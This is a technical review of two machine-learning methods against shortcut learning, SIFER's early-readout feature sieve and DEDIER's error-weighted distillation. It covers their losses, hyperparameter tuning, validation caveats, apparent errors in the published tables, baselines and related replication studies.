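DEDIER needs an early readout's mistakes, but SIFER can also use its correct answers. If a small head on an early layer can predict the label, SIFER trains the layers below until the head no longer can. Tiwari and Shenoy reason that a network can compute simple features early, and that these features then spread through the deeper layers and interfere with learning harder ones.

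### The training loop

Each batch of images produces both the network's final output and the early readout. SIFER uses three cross-entropy losses. Cross-entropy compares output probabilities *p* with target probabilities *t* by computing −Σ *t* ln *p* over the classes. When the target is the true label, this is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class.

| Loss | Output | Target | Weight | What it updates | When |
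|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main loss, *L*₁ | network's final output | true label | α₁ | the main network | every batch |
| Head loss, *L*₂ | early readout | true label | α₂ | the head only | every batch |
| Forgetting loss, *L*f | early readout | 1/*n* for each of *n* classes | α₃ | the layers below the head | every *F*-th batch |

On an ordinary batch, training minimises α₁*L*₁ + α₂*L*₂. The main network learns the task, and the head learns to predict the label from the early layer's current output. After every *F* batches, Tiwari and Shenoy run a forgetting step, in which they freeze the head, apply α₃*L*f to its readout and update only the layers below it. The layers above the head don't need to be frozen, because the head branches off before them and they get no gradient from this loss.

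The head stays fixed during forgetting in the prose of Tiwari and Shenoy's paper and in Google's 2024 summary, but the paper's pseudocode omits this. It adds the forgetting loss to the other two losses on every *F*-th batch, then does one backward pass and one update. Taken literally, this would push the head towards equal probabilities along with the layers beneath it. Training could then minimize the forgetting loss by shrinking the head's weights to zero while the early layers kept every feature, so the method only makes sense with the head fixed. On the animal dataset NICO, where the chosen weights were 1 for the head loss and 75 for the forgetting loss, those batches would train the head almost entirely to give every class the same probability.

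To limit the search, Tiwari and Shenoy set α₁ to 10. They tune five other settings on validation data:

- the head's position (the end of stage 1, 2 or 3);
- its size (1 to 9 ResNet blocks);
- α₂, between 0.1 and 100 on a logarithmic scale;
- α₃, over the same range;
- *F*, from 10 to 90 batches in steps of ten.

The learning rate stays at 0.001. These are the final values from the search, plus a last column with the number of blocks an image passes through before the readout.

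| Dataset | Head after stage | Head size (blocks) | α₂ | α₃ | *F* | Blocks before the readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAR, tuned on held-out training pictures | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4.5 | 70 | 8 |
| BAR, tuned on test-set pictures | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 30 | 6 |
| CelebA | 2 | 2 | 25 | 15 | 50 | 6 |
| NICO | 1 | 2 | 1 | 75 | 70 | 4 |
| ImageNet-9 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4.5 | 70 | 10 |

On ImageNet-9, the readout came after more blocks than the eight that precede the network's own prediction, and in the first BAR setting it came after the same number. In those two cases, the erased features are hard to describe as available early and with little computation. The head may have had enough capacity to find almost anything the full network could, so useful features must have been spared largely because the forgetting was limited in strength. The NICO setup is closest to the original idea, with a small head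 on the first stage.

### The forgetting loss for two classes

The forgetting loss has a target of 50% for each class. If the head gives a picture 99% for "waterbird" and 1% for "landbird", the loss is −½ ln 0.99 − ½ ln 0.01 = 0.005 + 2.303, or 2.31. The loss falls to 1.20 for an output of (0.9, 0.1) and 0.71 for (0.6, 0.4). It reaches its minimum of ln 2, or 0.69, when the head gives each class 50%.

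The minimum forgetting loss is above zero and rises with the number of classes. It is 1.79 for BAR's six actions and 2.30 for NICO's ten animals. A loss of 2.30 would therefore mean that the head is completely uninformative on NICO but almost fully confident on a two-class task.

The forgetting loss does not depend on the true label. If the head is 99% sure that a picture shows a waterbird, the forgetting loss is 2.31 whether the bird over the water is a waterbird or a landbird. The ordinary head loss would be 0.01 for the waterbird and 4.61 for the landbird. With two classes, the forgetting loss is always the average of the ordinary losses that the two possible labels would give.

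The sieve can erase a feature using aligned pictures alone, so SIFER is usable on BAR, which has no conflicting training pictures. However, the forgetting loss treats shortcut and core features identically. If the head reached 99% by detecting the shape of the bird, the forgetting step would suppress that shape just as strongly. The core feature survives only to the extent that the head cannot find it or the main loss restores it.

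Training the early layers to make the head output equal probabilities is also safer than training them to maximise its error. On a two-class task, a head that is always wrong carries as much information as one that is always right, because flipping its answers makes them all correct. A target of (0.5, 0.5) does not reward consistently wrong answers.

The equal target fits less well when the classes are unequal in size. About 15% of CelebA's training pictures show blond people, so a head that learned nothing from the pictures would settle near 85% "not blond" and 15% "blond". The forgetting loss for that output is 1.03, well above the minimum of 0.69. Even if no trace of hair colour or gender remained, the forgetting step would keep moving the early layers to cancel the head's preference for the larger class, and the head would then relearn it. This probably does little damage, but some of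 the forgetting on CelebA may have only corrected for class size.

Forgetting can still be a strong influence late in training, when the main network already fits its training pictures, even though α₃ is small beside α₁ when averaged over all batches (0.3 against 10 on CelebA). The gradient of a cross-entropy with respect to each class score is the output probability minus the target probability. Once the main network gives the right class 99%, the gradient of its loss on each score has a magnitude of only 0.01. For a head output of (0.99, 0.01), the forgetting loss, whose target is (0.5, 0.5), has a gradient of magnitude 0.49 on each score.

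### Why the head has to keep learning

A uniform readout shows only that one head can no longer predict the label. Suppose the early layer outputs two numbers, *a* and *b*, which are both +1 when the background is water and −1 when it is land. If the head computes its score for "waterbird" as 4.6*a* and ignores *b*, it assigns "waterbird" a probability of 99% when the background is water.

A forgetting step sends a gradient back through the head, and the gradient reaching each number is proportional to the head's weight on that number. The weight on *b* is zero, so only the part of the network that produces *a* changes. After enough steps, *a* is 0 for every picture, the head outputs (0.5, 0.5), and the forgetting loss is at its minimum. But *b* still encodes the background perfectly, and later layers can use it.

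If the head then trains on the label again, its weight moves to *b*, because *b* predicts the label, and the readout returns to 99%. The next forgetting step can then act on *b*. A real stage 1 outputs about 200,000 numbers, many of which respond to the same colours and textures, so the sieve may have to repeat the training and forgetting steps many times. A single forgetting step weakens only what the current head uses, which is much less than "all information that leads to nontrivial readouts", as Google's summary describes it.

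Retraining helps only with information that the head could in principle decode. On NICO, the head had two blocks and was attached to stage 1, with six more blocks of the main network above it. If the early layers learned to encode the background in a form that six blocks can decode but two cannot, the readout would be uniform and the network could still rely on the background. The method's benefits depend on the same difference in decoding ability, because a core feature survives the sieve when the small head cannot decode it but the larger upper network can. A fresh classifier on the trained network could be used to measure whether shortcuts also survive this way in practice.

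The main loss also works against the erasure. The shortcut still predicts the training labels, so on every ordinary batch the main loss can push the early layers to compute it again. SIFER's forgetting steps therefore suppress a feature more than they erase it. The rest of training tends to bring the feature back, and the final network reflects the balance between the two.

### Too little forgetting and too much

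Tiwari and Shenoy recognise that identifying and erasing features "may interfere with each other", so they use validation data to choose *F*, the interval between forgetting steps. If the steps are too close together, the head has no time to recover between them. Its output is still near (0.5, 0.5), where the gradient of the forgetting loss is almost zero, so the next step removes little. If the steps are too far apart, the main network has dozens of batches to rebuild the shortcut and adapt its upper layers to it.

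When α₃ is too small, the network ends up much like one trained in the ordinary way. The shortcut may weaken a little in the early layers, but if it still predicts the label, the upper layers can use it by multiplying it by larger weights.

Too large a value does more harm. The forgetting loss alone is lowest when the early layer gives the same output for every picture, because no head could then tell the classes apart. Only the main loss prevents this collapse, which would reduce accuracy to that of a constant guess. Well before that point, strong forgetting would begin to remove core features along with shortcuts, starting with whichever the head used most. Even moderate forgetting could hurt when the core feature is itself the simple one, and Tiwari and Shenoy acknowledge that a simple feature may be the best one available.

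The damage also depends on the head's size and position. A small head on stage 1 can find only a narrow set of features, which limits the damage and may be why NICO could tolerate a large α₃ of 75. A large head on stage 3 can find many more features, and the two configurations with the largest heads ended up with an α₃ of 4.5. This is only a plausible reading, because the table has just five rows and five hyperparameters vary together across them.

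Little published work has tried to change the feature sieve itself. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Joshi, Shah and Verma, ICLR workshop, 2025) proposes a modified sieve, a penalty on correlations between neurons so that they learn different features, and a feature-building method called self-supervised augmentation. The techniques were tested on "a custom dataset". The abstract does not specify the change to the sieve or give any accuracy figures, so it provides no evidence that the modification improves on SIFER. Results on a custom dataset also could not be compared directly with SIFER's published results.

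### What tuning on validation data can guarantee

Tiwari and Shenoy claim that choosing the settings by validation error ensures that SIFER does better than ordinary training "at a minimum", because the search includes training without forgetting. In their later summary, they say only that they expect to find settings at least as good as the baseline.

If the search includes ordinary training, the candidate with the best validation score will do at least as well as ordinary training on the validation images. But the ranges in the paper's appendix leave out ordinary training. The smallest α₃ is 0.1 and the largest *F* is 90, so every candidate does some forgetting. The weakest combination would be very close to ordinary training, though a search that samples from these ranges might never try it.

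A high validation score also has to carry over to the test pictures. If both sets come from the same distribution, it mostly will, apart from the luck involved in picking the best of many candidates on a limited set of pictures. If the distributions differ, it may not. Suppose someone tunes on 1,000 bird pictures with the same mix as the Waterbirds training set, 950 aligned and 50 conflicting. A network that uses only the background gets 950 right, while one that recognises the bird with 93% accuracy in every group gets 930. Selecting by validation accuracy would favour the first network, but on a test set split evenly between aligned and conflicting pictures, it would score 50% and the second would score 93%.

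SIFER's own datasets fall on both sides of this line. Tiwari and Shenoy give the share of conflicting examples in each part of the data:

| Dataset | Conflicting, validation | Conflicting, test | Score used for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAR, tuned on held-out training pictures | 0% | 100% | average accuracy |
| BAR, tuned on test-set pictures | 100% | 100% | average accuracy |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 0.9% | accuracy averaged over groups |
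| NICO | 10% | 10% | average accuracy |
| ImageNet-9, then ImageNet-A | 0% | 100% | average accuracy |

The argument can hold approximately for the three rows where the two shares match, but it gives no assurance for the other two. Even so, with validation pictures taken from the training set, SIFER scored 65.75% on BAR, against 35.32% for ordinary training. The validation score can't explain this, since it gave no credit for handling conflicting pictures. One possible reason is that the search ranges included no candidate without forgetting, so the search could not choose to keep the shortcut entirely. When Tiwari and Shenoy tuned on a fifth of the test set instead, SIFER rose to 72.08%, so the choice of validation pictures made a difference of about six points.

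Tiwari and Shenoy's experiment with CIFAR-MNIST, which stacks digits and photographs, shows most directly how SIFER depends on its validation data. They trained SIFER on images where both halves predicted the label, but tuned it on validation images with the digits randomised, so that only the photograph was useful. They then tested it with the photographs randomised and only the digit predictive. SIFER scored 48.93%, which is about chance, while ordinary training scored 100%. Tiwari and Shenoy rightly present this as evidence that users can control which feature the sieve keeps, but it also contradicts any general reading of their guarantee.

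SIFER's training losses used no information about which features are spurious, but validation in some experiments did. In the toy tasks, Tiwari and Shenoy had to know which feature to randomise in the validation set. On CelebA, they chose settings by the accuracy averaged over the four combinations of hair colour and gender, which requires knowing the gender of the people in the validation pictures. Blond men count for a quarter of that score but make up 0.9% of the pictures, so the score is also sensitive to a few images. The BAR setting with held-out training pictures and the ImageNet-9 experiment are cleaner tests of their claim that SIFER needs no such information.

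The ranking of whole methods also depends on the dataset. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared published worst-group accuracies and found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++, a dataset related to NICO. Results on the two datasets were negatively correlated. These methods differ far more than two settings of one sieve do, so the result is only suggestive for SIFER, but it gives little reason to expect a choice made on one distribution to transfer to another.

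Later research has looked for ways to avoid labeling the shortcut in the validation set. The ICLR 2025 SCSL Workshop's *Accepted Papers* (2025) include EVaLS, a method that retrains only a network's last layer. It splits the data into inferred environments with different correlations and selects the model with the highest accuracy on its worst environment. Its abstract reports competitive worst-group accuracy. Another abstract from the workshop attributes the success of last-layer retraining mainly to better group balance in the held-out data. SIFER picks all five of its tuned settings by validation score, so a selection criterion like EVaLS's could be useful when the shortcut is unknown.

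## What the feature sieve changed in trained networks

SIFER can suppress either feature depending on its settings, so its effects are easiest to see on data where the experimenter controls both. Tiwari and Shenoy used CIFAR-MNIST, the digit-and-photograph task, to compare an ordinarily trained network with one trained with the sieve. They measured how decodable each half was at different layers and epochs.

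In the ordinarily trained network, the photograph was partly decodable from the earlier layers, but the higher layers represented the digit and kept little information about the photograph. With the sieve, the early layers carried less information about the digit, and the photograph became more decodable from the higher layers. The forgetting loss never updates the higher layers, so their gain must come from the main loss, which favored another way of predicting the label once the digit was harder to decode.

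The caption for these curves describes the network as a ResNet-50, but the paper's appendix says that all the experiments used ResNet-18, so it is unclear which layers the curves refer to. Being able to decode the photograph also doesn't show that the network uses it. To test this, Tiwari and Shenoy randomised one feature at a time in the test images and measured the network's accuracy.

### Accuracy with one feature randomised

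Tiwari and Shenoy trained each network on images where both features predicted the label, and tuned it on validation images where only one of them did. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across runs. Chance is 50%.

| Dataset, and the feature it was tuned for | Simple feature randomised, ordinary training | Simple feature randomised, SIFER | Complex feature randomised, ordinary training | Complex feature randomised, SIFER |
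|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, digit shape | 56.96 ± 6.59 | 99.54 ± 0.19 | 92.21 ± 3.92 | 58.14 ± 10.69 |
| Colored MNIST, colour | 49.20 ± 2.60 | 52.44 ± 1.22 | 96.27 ± 0.99 | 99.64 ± 1.30 |
| CIFAR-MNIST, photograph | 58.14 ± 1.60 | 62.37 ± 4.62 | 100 | 48.93 ± 1.92 |
| CIFAR-MNIST, digit | 49.20 ± 2.60 | 47.17 ± 0.14 | 100 | 99.83 ± 0.29 |

When Tiwari and Shenoy tuned the sieve for digit shape on Colored MNIST, the network scored 99.54% on images with random colours, compared with 56.96% after ordinary training. Networks are hard to train away from simple features. Shah and colleagues found that small networks relied on one simple feature even when 249 complex ones also predicted the label. This bias persisted across architectures, activation functions and optimisers, and under standard regularisation methods such as dropout.

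The CIFAR-MNIST result is much weaker. SIFER's network, tuned for the photograph, scored 48.93% when only the digit was informative, so it had stopped using the digit. But it scored just 62.37% when only the photograph was informative, so it had barely learned the core feature. Cars and trucks are not that hard to tell apart, since Shah and colleagues' GoogLeNet learned to do it when trained on the photograph half alone.

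One possible reason is that the head found features of the photograph as well as the digit, so the forgetting steps suppressed both. The network also may not have trained long enough to learn the harder feature. Training the same network on images with random digits from the start would help separate these explanations by showing how well it can learn the photographs when there is no shortcut to remove.

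### Errors in the table

Some of the values in this table look wrong. Ordinary training has the same result, 49.20 ± 2.60, on both datasets, which is very unlikely for two different experiments. The mean 58.14 also appears twice, with different standard deviations.

A network's two scores also constrain each other. When one feature is random, it agrees with the other feature in about half of the test images, and the network can get all of those right in both tests. In the other half, the features point to different classes, so an answer that is right when the label follows the digit is wrong when the label follows the photograph. The network's accuracies on these images in the two tests therefore add up to 100%, and its two overall scores can add up to at most about 150%, provided that both tests draw the random feature from the same two classes.

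Two pairs of scores exceed this limit by about eight points, and both include 58.14%. SIFER's scores on Colored MNIST when tuned for shape add up to 157.7%, and ordinary training's scores on the photograph row of CIFAR-MNIST add up to 158.1%. The other score in each pair is close to 100%, so the 58.14% should be about 50%. The excess is too large to come from random variation in the test images. The most likely explanation is a copying error, though the two scores in a pair might also come from different saved versions of the network.

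Correcting these values would strengthen SIFER's results. The corrected Colored MNIST values would mean that the sieve had almost completely removed the network's reliance on colour. On CIFAR-MNIST, SIFER's lead with the digit randomised would grow from 4 points to about 12, because a network that always follows the digit must score about 50% when the digit is random.

By the same arithmetic, SIFER's two scores on the photograph row add up to 111.3%, which implies an accuracy of about 61% on images whose halves agree. Ordinary training gets essentially all of these images right, since they are the same kind as the training set. The sieve therefore raised accuracy by about 12 points on images with random digits but lowered it a great deal on familiar images.

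The standard deviation of 1.30 beside SIFER's 99.64% is also impossible if it comes from five runs, as the paper says, because accuracy cannot exceed 100% and five runs with that mean can have a standard deviation of at most 0.8. Despite these problems, the table still shows that SIFER succeeds clearly on Colored MNIST and weakly on CIFAR-MNIST, but its smaller differences are not reliable.

### Results on real photographs

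Tiwari and Shenoy compare SIFER with many other methods on real photographs. For each comparison, the table shows the highest-scoring competing method, even if that method uses labels for the shortcut.

| Dataset and measure | Ordinary training | Best rival | SIFER |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAR, tuned on held-out training pictures | 35.32 ± 0.46 | ESB, 64.40 ± 0.20 | 65.75 ± 1.84 |
| BAR, tuned on test-set pictures | 51.85 ± 5.92 | DebiAN, 69.88 ± 2.92 | 72.08 ± 0.38 |
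| CelebA, averaged over groups | 70.25 ± 0.35 | EnD, 91.21 ± 0.22 | 89.00 ± 0.92 |
| CelebA, conflicting pictures | 52.52 ± 0.19 | CSAD, 87.53 | 88.04 ± 1.25 |
| NICO | 75.87 | NAS-OoD, 88.72 | 86.20 ± 0.85 |
| ImageNet-9 | 90.8 ± 0.6 | CaaM, 95.70 | 97.78 ± 0.12 |
| ImageNet-A | 24.9 ± 1.1 | LWBC, 35.97 ± 0.49 | 39.98 ± 0.81 |

SIFER beats ordinary training everywhere, usually by a wide margin, but its lead over the best rivals is much smaller. On BAR, it leads in both validation settings, but each lead is smaller than the standard deviation across runs of one of the two methods compared. It leads ESB, which trains a varied set of classifiers, by 1.35 points, and SIFER's standard deviation is 1.84. It leads DebiAN, which alternates between training a network that looks for biases and one that unlearns them, by 2.2 points, and DebiAN's standard deviation is 2.92.

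Tiwari and Shenoy point out that SIFER, which used no test images for tuning, did better than most of the methods that did. It beat five of the eight, but two of those five, PGI and EIIL, were within 0.6 points of it, so only the other three were clearly behind.

On CelebA, EnD (91.21%) and CSAD (89.36%) have higher accuracy than SIFER (89.00%), averaged over the four combinations of hair colour and gender. Both use gender labels in training and SIFER doesn't, so coming this close is a good result. Among the methods without such labels, SIFER essentially ties with LWBC, which uses a committee of classifiers to find conflicting pictures and gives them more weight. LWBC scores 88.90% on average and 87.22% on conflicting pictures. SIFER has the best score on conflicting pictures, but LWBC, EnD and CSAD are all within one point of it.

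The improvement on conflicting pictures does not seem to have reduced accuracy on the others. If "conflicting" means only blond men, average accuracy over the other three groups rises from 76.2% under ordinary training to 89.3% with SIFER. If it also includes non-blond women, average accuracy over the two aligned groups rises from 88.0% to 90.0%. These results can't be compared directly with DEDIER's on the same dataset, because Tiwari and colleagues report worst-group accuracy for DEDIER.

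On NICO, SIFER scores 86.20%, about one point above DecAug, a method that trains with context labels. NAS-OoD scores 2.5 points higher than SIFER, but Tiwari and Shenoy list it separately because it searches for a better network architecture, and they say a direct comparison would be unfair. That is reasonable for judging training methods, but someone who only wants the most accurate classifier would pick NAS-OoD.

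SIFER's clearest advantage is on ImageNet-A, where it beats LWBC by 4 points, about five times the larger of their two standard deviations. It still misclassifies three in five of the images.

Tiwari and Shenoy overstate some of these gains. They report relative improvements of 3 to 11% on BAR, NICO and ImageNet-A, but the improvement on NICO is 1.1% over DecAug. They also claim a 4% relative gain on ImageNet-9, which matches the gain over LWBC, but the gain over CaaM, the best competing method, is 2.2%. The abstract in the published conference record gives 11.4% for ImageNet-A, while the figures in the table work out to 11.1%.

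Tiwari and Shenoy compared the networks using Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that contributed most to a prediction. In the six pictures they show, three from BAR and three from NICO, it highlights the main object for SIFER's network and the background for the ordinary network. Six examples can't show how often this happens. Changing the background and checking whether the prediction changes, as Kirichenko and colleagues did on Waterbirds, would be a much stronger test.

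### Where the networks started

SIFER's networks for real photographs started from ImageNet weights, so the comparison with ordinary training is fair only if the ordinary network also started from them. Tiwari and Shenoy's appendix briefly describes each rival method but doesn't give its starting weights.

The ordinary-training scores in SIFER's table for ImageNet-9 and ImageNet-A almost certainly come from *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (2019). That paper introduced ReBias, which trains a network to differ from one deliberately biased towards texture. It reports exactly the same scores for an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, 90.8% on ImageNet-9 and 24.9% on ImageNet-A. The ImageNet-A score for another method, RUBi, also matches at 27.7%.

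Starting from ImageNet-pretrained weights helps a great deal on ImageNet-9, because the dataset is a subset of ImageNet. The network has already been trained on the same pictures, with more detailed labels than ImageNet-9's nine classes. A network that can tell many breeds of dog apart has little left to learn about the class "dog". Some of the lead over ordinary training could therefore come from the starting weights rather than the sieve.

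The images may not match either. *RC2020 Report* (2021), an independent attempt to reproduce ReBias, had to rebuild the ImageNet subset from the list of subclasses because the exact subset had not been provided. Tiwari and Shenoy say they followed the ReBias setup, but cite a different paper, on image backgrounds, as the source of the dataset.

SIFER's tables give a rough idea of how much the starting weights matter. They include SSL+ERM, which is ordinary training after self-supervised learning, where a network learns from images without labels. The last column shows how much of SIFER's gain over ordinary training alone is also achieved by SSL+ERM.

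| Dataset and measure | Ordinary training | SSL+ERM | SIFER | Share of SIFER's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAR, tuned on held-out training pictures | 35.32 | 60.88 | 65.75 | 84% |
| CelebA, averaged over groups | 70.25 | 80.48 | 89.00 | 55% |
| CelebA, conflicting pictures | 52.52 | 66.79 | 88.04 | 40% |
| ImageNet-9 | 90.8 | 94.18 | 97.78 | 48% |
| ImageNet-A | 24.9 | 34.21 | 39.98 | 62% |

On BAR, better initial features alone account for most of the improvement. CelebA gives the strongest evidence for the sieve, since SIFER beats SSL+ERM there by 21 points on conflicting images. The comparison is only approximate because SSL+ERM starts from self-supervised features and SIFER starts from weights trained on ImageNet labels, which could be better or worse. The missing baseline is a ResNet-18 with SIFER's starting weights and the same amount of tuning, but no forgetting steps.

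Other papers also suggest that 35.32% is a weak baseline for BAR. *Model Debiasing by Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) reports 53.5% for ordinary training. *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* (2024) got better results on BAR from ordinary training than two earlier papers had reported, and found that two debiasing methods sometimes did worse than ordinary training, especially on a biased version of CelebA.

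Pretraining is common on BAR because the dataset is small. *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (2022) uses an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 for BAR for this reason, but starts from random weights on Waterbirds. *CosFairNet* (2024) also uses pretrained models. Its ordinary network reached 70.55%, close to SIFER's best result, but 1% of its training pictures were conflicting, while SIFER's training set had none. With 5% conflicting pictures, ordinary training reached 82.53%.

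These figures also show how much a few conflicting pictures help. Tiwari and Shenoy note that reweighting methods such as LWBC typically move some conflicting pictures from the BAR test set into training, where they make up 1% of the data. SIFER matched or beat those methods without this help. In *CosFairNet*'s comparison at 1%, the six earlier debiasing methods scored between 70.16% and 73.36%, at most three points above ordinary training. Debiasing methods may look much better on BAR when the ordinary network starts from weaker weights.

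Starting weights may also change how a network comes to rely on a shortcut. Tsoy and Konstantinov measured where fine-tuned networks and networks trained from scratch lost information about the core feature. In both, this loss of information was concentrated in the last blocks, and it seemed more concentrated in the networks trained from scratch. Different factors also explained the loss in each type of network, which Tsoy and Konstantinov interpret as a sign of different mechanisms. SIFER's results on real photographs therefore may not carry over to networks trained from scratch.

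### Tuning and testing on the same pictures

Tiwari and Shenoy reached 72.08% on BAR when they used test pictures to choose the hyperparameters and decide when to stop training. Even if they left those pictures out of the final score, they tuned on the same unfamiliar backgrounds that appear in the test, so the figure is optimistic for a user who has only biased data. The 65.75% they got by tuning on held-out training pictures is a better estimate for that user.

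A similar problem affects ImageNet-9, where Tiwari and Shenoy report accuracy on the same validation set they used for tuning and early stopping. Keeping the best of many settings raises the score on that set, partly through luck. The effect is probably small next to the seven-point lead over ordinary training, but it matters more for the two-point lead over CaaM. ImageNet-A does not have this problem, because none of its pictures were in the validation set.

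Papers often compare BAR figures without accounting for these differences. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025), which trains on synthetic images that exaggerate the bias, reports 72.81% on BAR and a 2.93-point lead over the second-best method, DebiAN. That ranking omits SIFER, which scored less than one point below 72.81%. The paper also compares LfF at 62.98% with LWBC at 62.03%. In SIFER's tables, LfF's figure comes from the setting that uses test images for validation, while LWBC's comes from the setting that does not. In the latter setting, LfF scored 48.15%. *Learning from Failure* (2020), which introduced both LfF and BAR, averaged its results over only three runs, so small differences between these methods mean little.

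### Independent tests

As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have published a rerun of SIFER on its original benchmarks. The closest follow-up is a modified sieve by Joshi and colleagues, whose abstract mentions only a custom dataset. The evidence for SIFER's accuracy on real photographs therefore still comes from its developers, including Tiwari and Shenoy, whose 2024 summary for Google repeats the paper's claims of gains of up to 11%.

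In the most relevant recent replication work, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) reimplemented five methods for correcting a network that relies on a shortcut, but not SIFER. Two were standard methods, one from Sagawa and colleagues that minimises the loss on the worst group and one from Kirichenko and colleagues that retrains the last layer. The other three use techniques for explaining a network's decisions.

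P-ClArC, the closest of the five to SIFER, also removes a shortcut from the network's internal representation. It finds the direction in a layer's output that corresponds to the shortcut and projects that direction out, so later layers can no longer use it. Someone first has to specify the shortcut by labelling examples with and without it. SIFER instead uses the auxiliary head to find whatever predicts the label, and updates the early layers repeatedly during training. Results for P-ClArC therefore provide little evidence about whether SIFER's automatic search works.

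Delzer and Bender did not test SIFER, but their experiments are informative about the conditions it would have to work under. They used very small datasets with strong shortcuts and kept the shortcut in the validation data, as in the harder BAR setting. This left so few conflicting examples to validate on that choosing a model and its hyperparameters became unreliable. SIFER could well have the same problem, since it has five hyperparameters to tune. Four of the five methods they tested needed group labels, and an automatic tool for producing those labels struggled with complex features and very small groups. The fifth method, which adds altered copies of the training images that break the link between the shortcut and the label, was the most consistent. SIFER would have been a useful comparison because it trains without group labels.

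*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) tests removing simple features more directly, though it edits the data and has no auxiliary head. One of its methods, LEACE, removes the class information that a linear classifier could use. This made every network learn more slowly and end with a higher loss. Unlike in SIFER, the erased features were not shortcuts, but the finding fits the CIFAR-MNIST result, where the network lost the easy feature and did not learn the harder one well.

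A stronger version, QLEACE, also removes information that a quadratic classifier could use, but it sometimes had the opposite effect. Two modern image architectures, Swin and ConvNeXt, learned very slowly for about 16 epochs, then their loss dropped sharply and ended lower than on the unedited data. The paper calls this "backfiring" and suggests that the editing introduced more complex information about the class, which the networks learned to use. SIFER could fail in a similar way if its early layers encode the shortcut in a form that the head can't read but later layers can.

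## Distillation weighted by early-readout errors

DEDIER uses the early readout's mistakes to set the weight of each training example while a small student network learns to match a larger teacher. It does not try to erase shortcut features. In the image experiments of Tiwari and colleagues, the teacher is a ResNet-50 and the student is a ResNet-18. In their text experiments, the teacher is the language model BERT and the student is DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

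### Why a student can be more biased than its teacher

Ordinary training compares a network's output with the correct label. Distillation compares it with the teacher's output, which carries more detail. A teacher might give one landbird a 97% probability of being a landbird and an odd-looking one only 70%. For each image, the student's loss is

(1 − λ) × label loss + λ × matching loss,

where λ is between 0 and 1. The label loss is the usual cross-entropy with the true label. The matching loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the student's and the teacher's probabilities, which is zero when they agree exactly. Both networks first divide their class scores by a "temperature" τ, and the divergence is then multiplied by τ². Scores of 2 and 0 become probabilities of 88% and 12% at a temperature of 1, but 62% and 38% at a temperature of 4, the value Lee and Lee use. Softer probabilities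 let the student learn more from the classes the teacher thinks unlikely.

A student can learn a shortcut even from a teacher that doesn't use it. If the teacher classified every Waterbirds training picture correctly, a student that used only the background would still agree with it on all but the 5% of pictures where bird and background conflict. A small student that can't match the teacher on every picture may lower its total loss more by fitting the common pictures closely than by learning to recognise the birds in the rare ones.

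Lee and Lee found large drops of this kind. Their teachers had worst-group accuracies of 90.8% on Waterbirds and 90.7% on CelebA. With λ = 0.5, the distilled students reached only 67.9% and 62.0%. With λ = 1, which removes the label loss, they reached 84.9% and 84.4%. This is probably because a rule based on the background nearly satisfies the label loss but poorly reproduces the teacher's probabilities, which vary between birds on the same background.

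In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) tested the problem more widely. They trained image and language models of several sizes, both normally and with eight debiasing methods, and distilled the larger models into smaller ones. On average, the students scored 5.1 points below their teachers on familiar test data and 7.3 points below on data where the shortcut fails. Students close in size to their teachers lost less. A larger teacher did not reliably help, and for the smallest student it sometimes widened the score gap between familiar and unfamiliar data.

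How much accuracy a student loses also depends on the strength of the shortcut and the distillation method. *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (2026) added handwritten digits that correlated with the class to training images. Accuracy fell as the share of these contaminated images rose, for every teacher-student pair. Methods that match the teacher's intermediate layers were more robust than those that match only its output, although some still lost up to 20 points when half the images were contaminated. DEDIER matches only the output. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) lists five earlier studies in which distillation harmed accuracy on minority groups, including Lee and Lee's.

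### The training loop

DEDIER adds one step between epochs of distillation. It starts with a weight of 1 for every training image and then proceeds as follows:

1. The student trains for one epoch, with each image's matching loss multiplied by that image's weight.
2. The auxiliary head trains for one epoch on the output of the chosen early stage. It uses the true labels and ordinary, unweighted cross-entropy.
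3. The head classifies every training image. If it gets an image right, the image's weight becomes 1. If it gets the image wrong, the weight becomes exp(β × m^α), where m is the head's confidence margin, written as a fraction from 0 to 1.
4. The loop returns to step 1 with the new weights.

The student repeats this for 100 epochs on Waterbirds, 60 on CelebA and 10 on each text dataset. The first epoch is plain distillation because all the weights are still 1.

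Tiwari and colleagues set λ = 1, so the student's own loss doesn't use the true labels. The labels affect the student only through the weights, where they identify the images the head misclassifies. A landbird over water that the head calls a waterbird with 88% probability has a margin of 0.76. With the Waterbirds settings (α = 0.05 and β = 4), its matching loss counts 52 times as much as that of a correctly classified image.

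The method works only if the head keeps making these mistakes. Its training weights every image equally, so the background still predicts the label for 95% of the images it learns from, even after the student starts to focus on the other 5%. This probably explains why the head's errors on that 5% persisted throughout training.

A weight has little effect once the student matches the teacher on an image, because it multiplies a mismatch close to zero. Continuing to flag a landbird over water therefore does little harm after the student has learned to classify it. But if the teacher is wrong about an image, a weight of 50 pushes the student to copy the mistake. The weights also make the loss larger overall. On Waterbirds, the average weight is about 6.7, and the formula doesn't scale it back to 1, so the student takes larger training steps than in plain distillation at the same learning rate.

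### How much the confidence margin matters

The constant β sets the largest possible weight, exp(β), which is about 55 when β is 4. The exponent α controls how quickly the weight approaches this maximum as the margin grows. The table shows the weights the formula gives at the settings Tiwari and colleagues chose for each dataset, followed by two other settings they tried on Waterbirds.

| Setting | α | β | Weight at a 1-point margin | At 50 points | At 90 points |
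|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, chosen | 0.05 | 4 | 24 | 48 | 53 |
| CelebA, chosen | 0.1 | 3.5 | 9 | 26 | 32 |
| CivilComments, chosen | 0.05 | 3 | 11 | 18 | 20 |
| MultiNLI, chosen | 0.2 | 3 | 3 | 14 | 19 |
| Waterbirds, larger α | 0.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 17 | 44 |
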